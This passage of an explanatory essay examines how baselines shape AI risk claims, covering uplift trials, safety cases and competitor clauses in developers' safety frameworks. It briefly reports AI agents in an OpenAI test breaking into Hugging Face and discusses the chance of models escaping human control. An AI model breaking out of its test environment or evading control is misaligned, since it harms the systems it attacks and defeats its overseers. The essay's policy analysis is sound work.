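The AI with 20 mistakes looks better than the one with 5 when they are judged by agreement. The number of disputes is misleading in the same way. Two people who always agree never call in the third reviewer, so all 15 of their mistakes stand. When the more accurate AI replaces one of them, it disagrees with the remaining person on 20 applications, including every one that either of them got wrong. The third reviewer can then correct those mistakes, so the process is probably safer, even though the disputes make it look less stable.

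Chen and colleagues suggest reserving expensive checks for critical cases in which the human and the AI disagree. That would help here, because the better AI is right in 15 of its 20 disagreements and the worse one is wrong in all 5. But nobody would discover the 15 mistakes that the worse AI shares with people. An organization could look for shared mistakes by adding test applications with known faults, much as the vendor in Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands.

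When the truth won't be known for years, a comparison like MARIA's may still be the best available. It can show that a new process behaves differently and where to look more closely. A claim that the new process is less risky would need some evidence about errors.

### What safety engineers would add

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. This criticism only partly applies to Clymer and colleagues. The developer in their example keeps testing after launch, but they say little about how it built the model.

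Applying ALARP late also limits the comparison, because once a model is finished, the main alternatives are to release it, add more safeguards or hold it back. A developer who applied ALARP from the start would also have to consider safeguards such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which may be much cheaper before training than after.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss harm that may have no upper limit, since the severity would seem infinite if an AI had even a negligible chance of ending humanity. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer can stop when further reductions in risk would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of making it even slightly less likely, and no finite cost could be disproportionate. To use ALARP here, someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe. The alternative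 is to set a fixed limit on its probability, like the one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues suggest for their example.

Habli and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole system in which people use an AI. Their "BIG" argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) links claims about the model to claims about the wider system and its effects on people. One of their examples shows how easily an analyst could choose the wrong baseline. A hospital's written procedure requires intensive care nurses to wait for a written prescription before giving a drug by drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that required the prescription first would look harmless compared with the written procedure, but it could delay urgent treatment compared with what nurses actually do.

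The York argument also includes the claims that no group bears only risk and that the AI does not entrench existing inequalities. Either claim can be false even when the average outcome improves. Suppose 900 large suppliers and 100 small ones each submit one application, and a human process wrongly rejects 10% of each group, or 100 in all. A new AI process wrongly rejects 5% of the large suppliers and 20% of the small ones, or 65 in all. Wrong rejections fall by 35% overall, but small suppliers are now twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. A safety case of the York kind would therefore have to compare the old and new processes separately for each group and justify the result to the small suppliers.

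## AI developers' policies: comparing with 2023, with earlier models and with competitors

In the misuse example, the AI assistant added $30 million a year of expected harm compared with a world without AI, but only $5 million compared with a world that already had similar assistants. Large AI developers face the same choice of baseline in their safety frameworks. These are mostly voluntary policies describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

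### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) name the two main options in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most "risk-enabling" models already available. These are not necessarily the most capable models, because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may help a criminal less than a less capable one that anyone can download and alter.

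A developer can also compare a new model with its previous one. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024 for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Even developers that use a fixed year choose different ones. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace rare experts in weapons development, and gives as an example baseline a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so OpenAI's baseline leaves out modern chatbots,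 while Anthropic's includes the early ones. Any help that a 2023 chatbot could already give therefore counts as added risk only under OpenAI's baseline.

A baseline fixed to one year doesn't shift when new models are released, but it gets harder to measure as time passes. Other technology has also improved since 2021, so some of the increase in risk since then is not due to AI.

### Measuring the difference

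The most direct measurement is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same difficult task. One group can use an AI model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

Active Site, a research organization, ran a trial of this kind in 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants given AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of biology tasks than those with only the internet, but they did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

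A researcher could give the control group an older model instead. In the invented trial below, each group has 100 people, and 36 of those with the new model succeed.

| What the control group can use | Successes in the control group | Extra successes with the new model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10 | 26 | 15 to 37 |
| The developer's previous model | 24 | 12 | −1 to 25 |
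| The riskiest model already available | 30 | 6 | −7 to 19 |

Success is 3.6 times as likely with the new model as with the internet alone, and the trial is easily large enough to detect that difference. It is 1.2 times as likely as with the riskiest model already available, but that difference could be due to chance, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift". The trial would need about 960 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points. A developer that switches to a post-AI baseline without enlarging its trials will therefore find less uplift and be more likely to miss uplift that exists.

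Many search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers have to block those answers if they want the internet-only group to serve as a pre-AI baseline. They still cannot remove what people have already learned from years of using chatbots.

Where a trial is impractical, developers can use expert estimates. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses them in its cyberattack models, which start from the risk with little or no AI. Suppose the expected damage in one scenario is $4 million a year without AI, $8 million with the models already available and $9 million once a new model is released. The new model adds $1 million measured against the post-AI baseline, while AI as a whole has added $5 million. Readers can calculate both increases because the analysts first estimated the damage without AI.

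### When the baseline is the speed of research

Developers also worry that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with the risks. For this risk, the baseline is a rate of progress. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is met when a fully automated AI researcher is better than any human, or when models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

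Anthropic has a similar threshold. A model can reach it by replacing all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The baseline for the doubling is the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest rate it has seen over a long period without much help from AI, whichever is higher.

Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to settle which baseline applies. Suppose AI models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. The easy ideas have since run out, and progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI's help, but with that help it is still 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, but the rate is the same as in the past. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in a case like this, because the threshold is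 meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

That is reasonable for a measure meant to warn of acceleration. But by Holland's definition of an effect, half of the progress in this example is due to AI. A company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without this measure showing it.

### Competitors in the 2025 frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

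| Company | How another developer's model could matter, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | If a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own |
| OpenAI | If a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower a model's security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
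| Meta | A model counted as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It looked for help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a competitor's behavior could change how the company handled a model it already considered dangerous. At Meta, Microsoft and perhaps Amazon, a competitor's behavior could affect whether the company considered the model dangerous. Outsiders would find the second comparison harder to notice, because the company never has to announce an exception.

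Meta's definition has another problem when two companies release models that could each enable the same attack. Neither model is critical under the definition, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The closest parallel they mention is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many others already study the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict regulation. French rail operators also compare new systems with existing ones, but only if the existing system has a good safety record.

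### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. Even then, it would first consult governments. An update in October 2024 added the broader clause in the table, which was still in version 2.2, from May 2025.

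That clause was an exception to a strict promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time.

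Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

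The new policy has more rules about how Anthropic may use comparisons. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must analyze the residual risk from each type of threat in absolute terms. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

Further requirements apply if Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. It then has to discuss:

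- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits there are in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would presumably decide whether the role was major. An outside review is required only if the report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

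Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic's commitments stricter. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good. And if one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

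None of these promises covers the case that prompted the rewrite, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the list. Under version 3.4, the public will therefore usually have a fuller account of the risk and of Anthropic's reasoning than under version 2.2, but less assurance about the result. Readers in 2026 will usually have no fixed limit to compare the risk with, whereas in 2025 they could check Anthropic's decisions against a promise to keep risk acceptable.

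### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it could adjust its own safeguards, but only after "rigorously" confirming the facts. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

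The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 40%. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop 45%. If a new company then released a similar model with no safeguards, the condition would let OpenAI weaken them further.

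OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary review, and OpenAI does not require any announcement of how much this factor mattered.

In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The new framework keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats, and the Preparedness Framework remains in force.

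The Preparedness Framework is likely to change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after AI agents in one of the company's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for its new practices.

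In November OpenAI described those practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses because the break-in showed that isolated test environments were not enough. These changes strengthen OpenAI's safeguards, but its published competitor clause still dates from April 2025.

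Google DeepMind made its most explicit statement about competitors in February 2025, when it said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that it removed this sentence in September 2025, but kept a statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reports that the company now starts tracking some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, Google DeepMind still argues that its security measures bring their full benefit only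 if the industry adopts them broadly.

### Does one developer's restraint reduce the total risk?

The case for competitor clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if misusers can use a competitor's model instead. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but list several conditions that must hold for it to be true.

In an invented example, 100 people try to misuse a certain kind of model each year. Each has a 10% chance of success with a model that has no safeguards and a 1% chance with one that has them. One developer has a model with safeguards, and a competitor releases an equally capable model without them. The table shows the expected number of successes if the first developer keeps its safeguards and if it drops them.

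| What misusers do | Safeguards kept | Safeguards dropped |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 use the competitor's model | 10 | 10 |
| 90 use the competitor's model | 9.1 | 10 |
| 40 use the competitor's model | 4.6 | 10 |
| All 100 use the competitor's model, and would do better with both models unguarded | 10 | 12 |

Dropping the safeguards makes a difference in every row except the first. In the second row, it increases successes by about 10%, and someone has to decide whether that is "meaningful". In the third, it more than doubles the number of successes.

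For all 100 people to switch, they must know that the competitor's model exists and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public and misusers may choose a famous model over a riskier one. People must also be able to switch easily. They probably can in most cases, but moving from an ordinary chatbot to a downloadable model can take computing power and technical skill.

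The last row depends on whether two models are more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this will often be the case, because models have different strengths. They cite work by Jones and colleagues on how people can combine models to cause harm.

The argument is weaker still for accidents, which happen to ordinary users who are not looking for the least guarded product. Suppose an unguarded chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to 10 in every million users, and a guarded one to 1 in a million. A competitor has 50 million users and no safeguards, so its chatbot harms 500 people. The developer has 200 million users and safeguards, so its chatbot harms 200. If the developer drops its safeguards to match the competitor, its chatbot harms 2,000 of its own users, and the total rises from 700 to 2,500.

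Risks from AI systems that escape human control may also add up. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and adding a second model could double that chance. If the two risks are independent and 1% each, the combined chance is 1.99%. It could be higher if escaped models helped each other.

The argument for matching a competitor is strongest for security against theft. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another one. This may be why the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with openly available models when a company decides how well to secure its own. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse and accidents.

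### What a developer would have to know

Even where the conditions hold, a developer has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. To judge a competitor's model, a developer might have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be exaggerated.

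Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can achieve the same result. A developer that overlooks a competitor's safeguards may wrongly conclude that they are weaker than its own, and lower its own to match.

The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of competitors. Suppose a developer examines ten companies that all have good safeguards, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one company's safeguards to be weak. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One mistake is enough to trigger the clauses, because they allow a developer to respond to a single careless competitor.

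OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation to prevent this, but its framework does not explain how the company would obtain it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information about competitors and will have to use its judgment. Developers could learn more by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint exercise in 2025, though a company with poor safeguards has little reason to take part.

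### Objections and replies

Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets the standard for everyone. When a company drops its safeguards, it gives others a reason to drop theirs, and this can happen without any company breaking a promise.

Developers have some answers to this. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the company it is responding to. If every developer kept such a promise, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use the clause, so only a company that had not made the promise could start the decline. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong protections could raise standards. Good safeguards can also be a commercial advantage, because customers and staff may prefer a company they trust.

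A slower decline is harder to prevent. Each new model may add only a little to the risk from those already on the market, yet the total can become unacceptable. The same can happen with a chain of medical devices that are each compared with the last. Alaga and Chen see this as the main danger of post-AI baselines, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called it "risk creep". Anthropic's absolute risk analyses would help to reveal it but would not by themselves stop it.

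A company that drops a safeguard because a competitor lacks it may also face legal liability. Having once protected the public against the danger, it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and it can't necessarily escape liability by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Meta's test of whether a catastrophe would have occurred without one particular model resembles the argument that those courts reject.

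Anthropic's strongest reply is that refusing to compare can also cause harm. If a careful developer stops and a reckless one takes the lead, the world may be less safe even though the careful developer's own risk has fallen to zero. This is a serious argument about whether to pause, but a much less persuasive reason to remove a filter or stop monitoring users, because a company can usually keep both safeguards and still compete. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, which isn't trivial but is very different from leaving the field. Anthropic partly recognizes this in its policy, where it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do.

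Alaga and Chen would let developers keep using post-AI baselines, but want each developer to state which baseline it uses, be more open about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the invented trial, a developer could meet the first request by reporting that its model produced 26 more successes than the internet alone and 6 more than the riskiest model available. No single developer can reduce the total risk on its own. For that, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies, probably governments, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.
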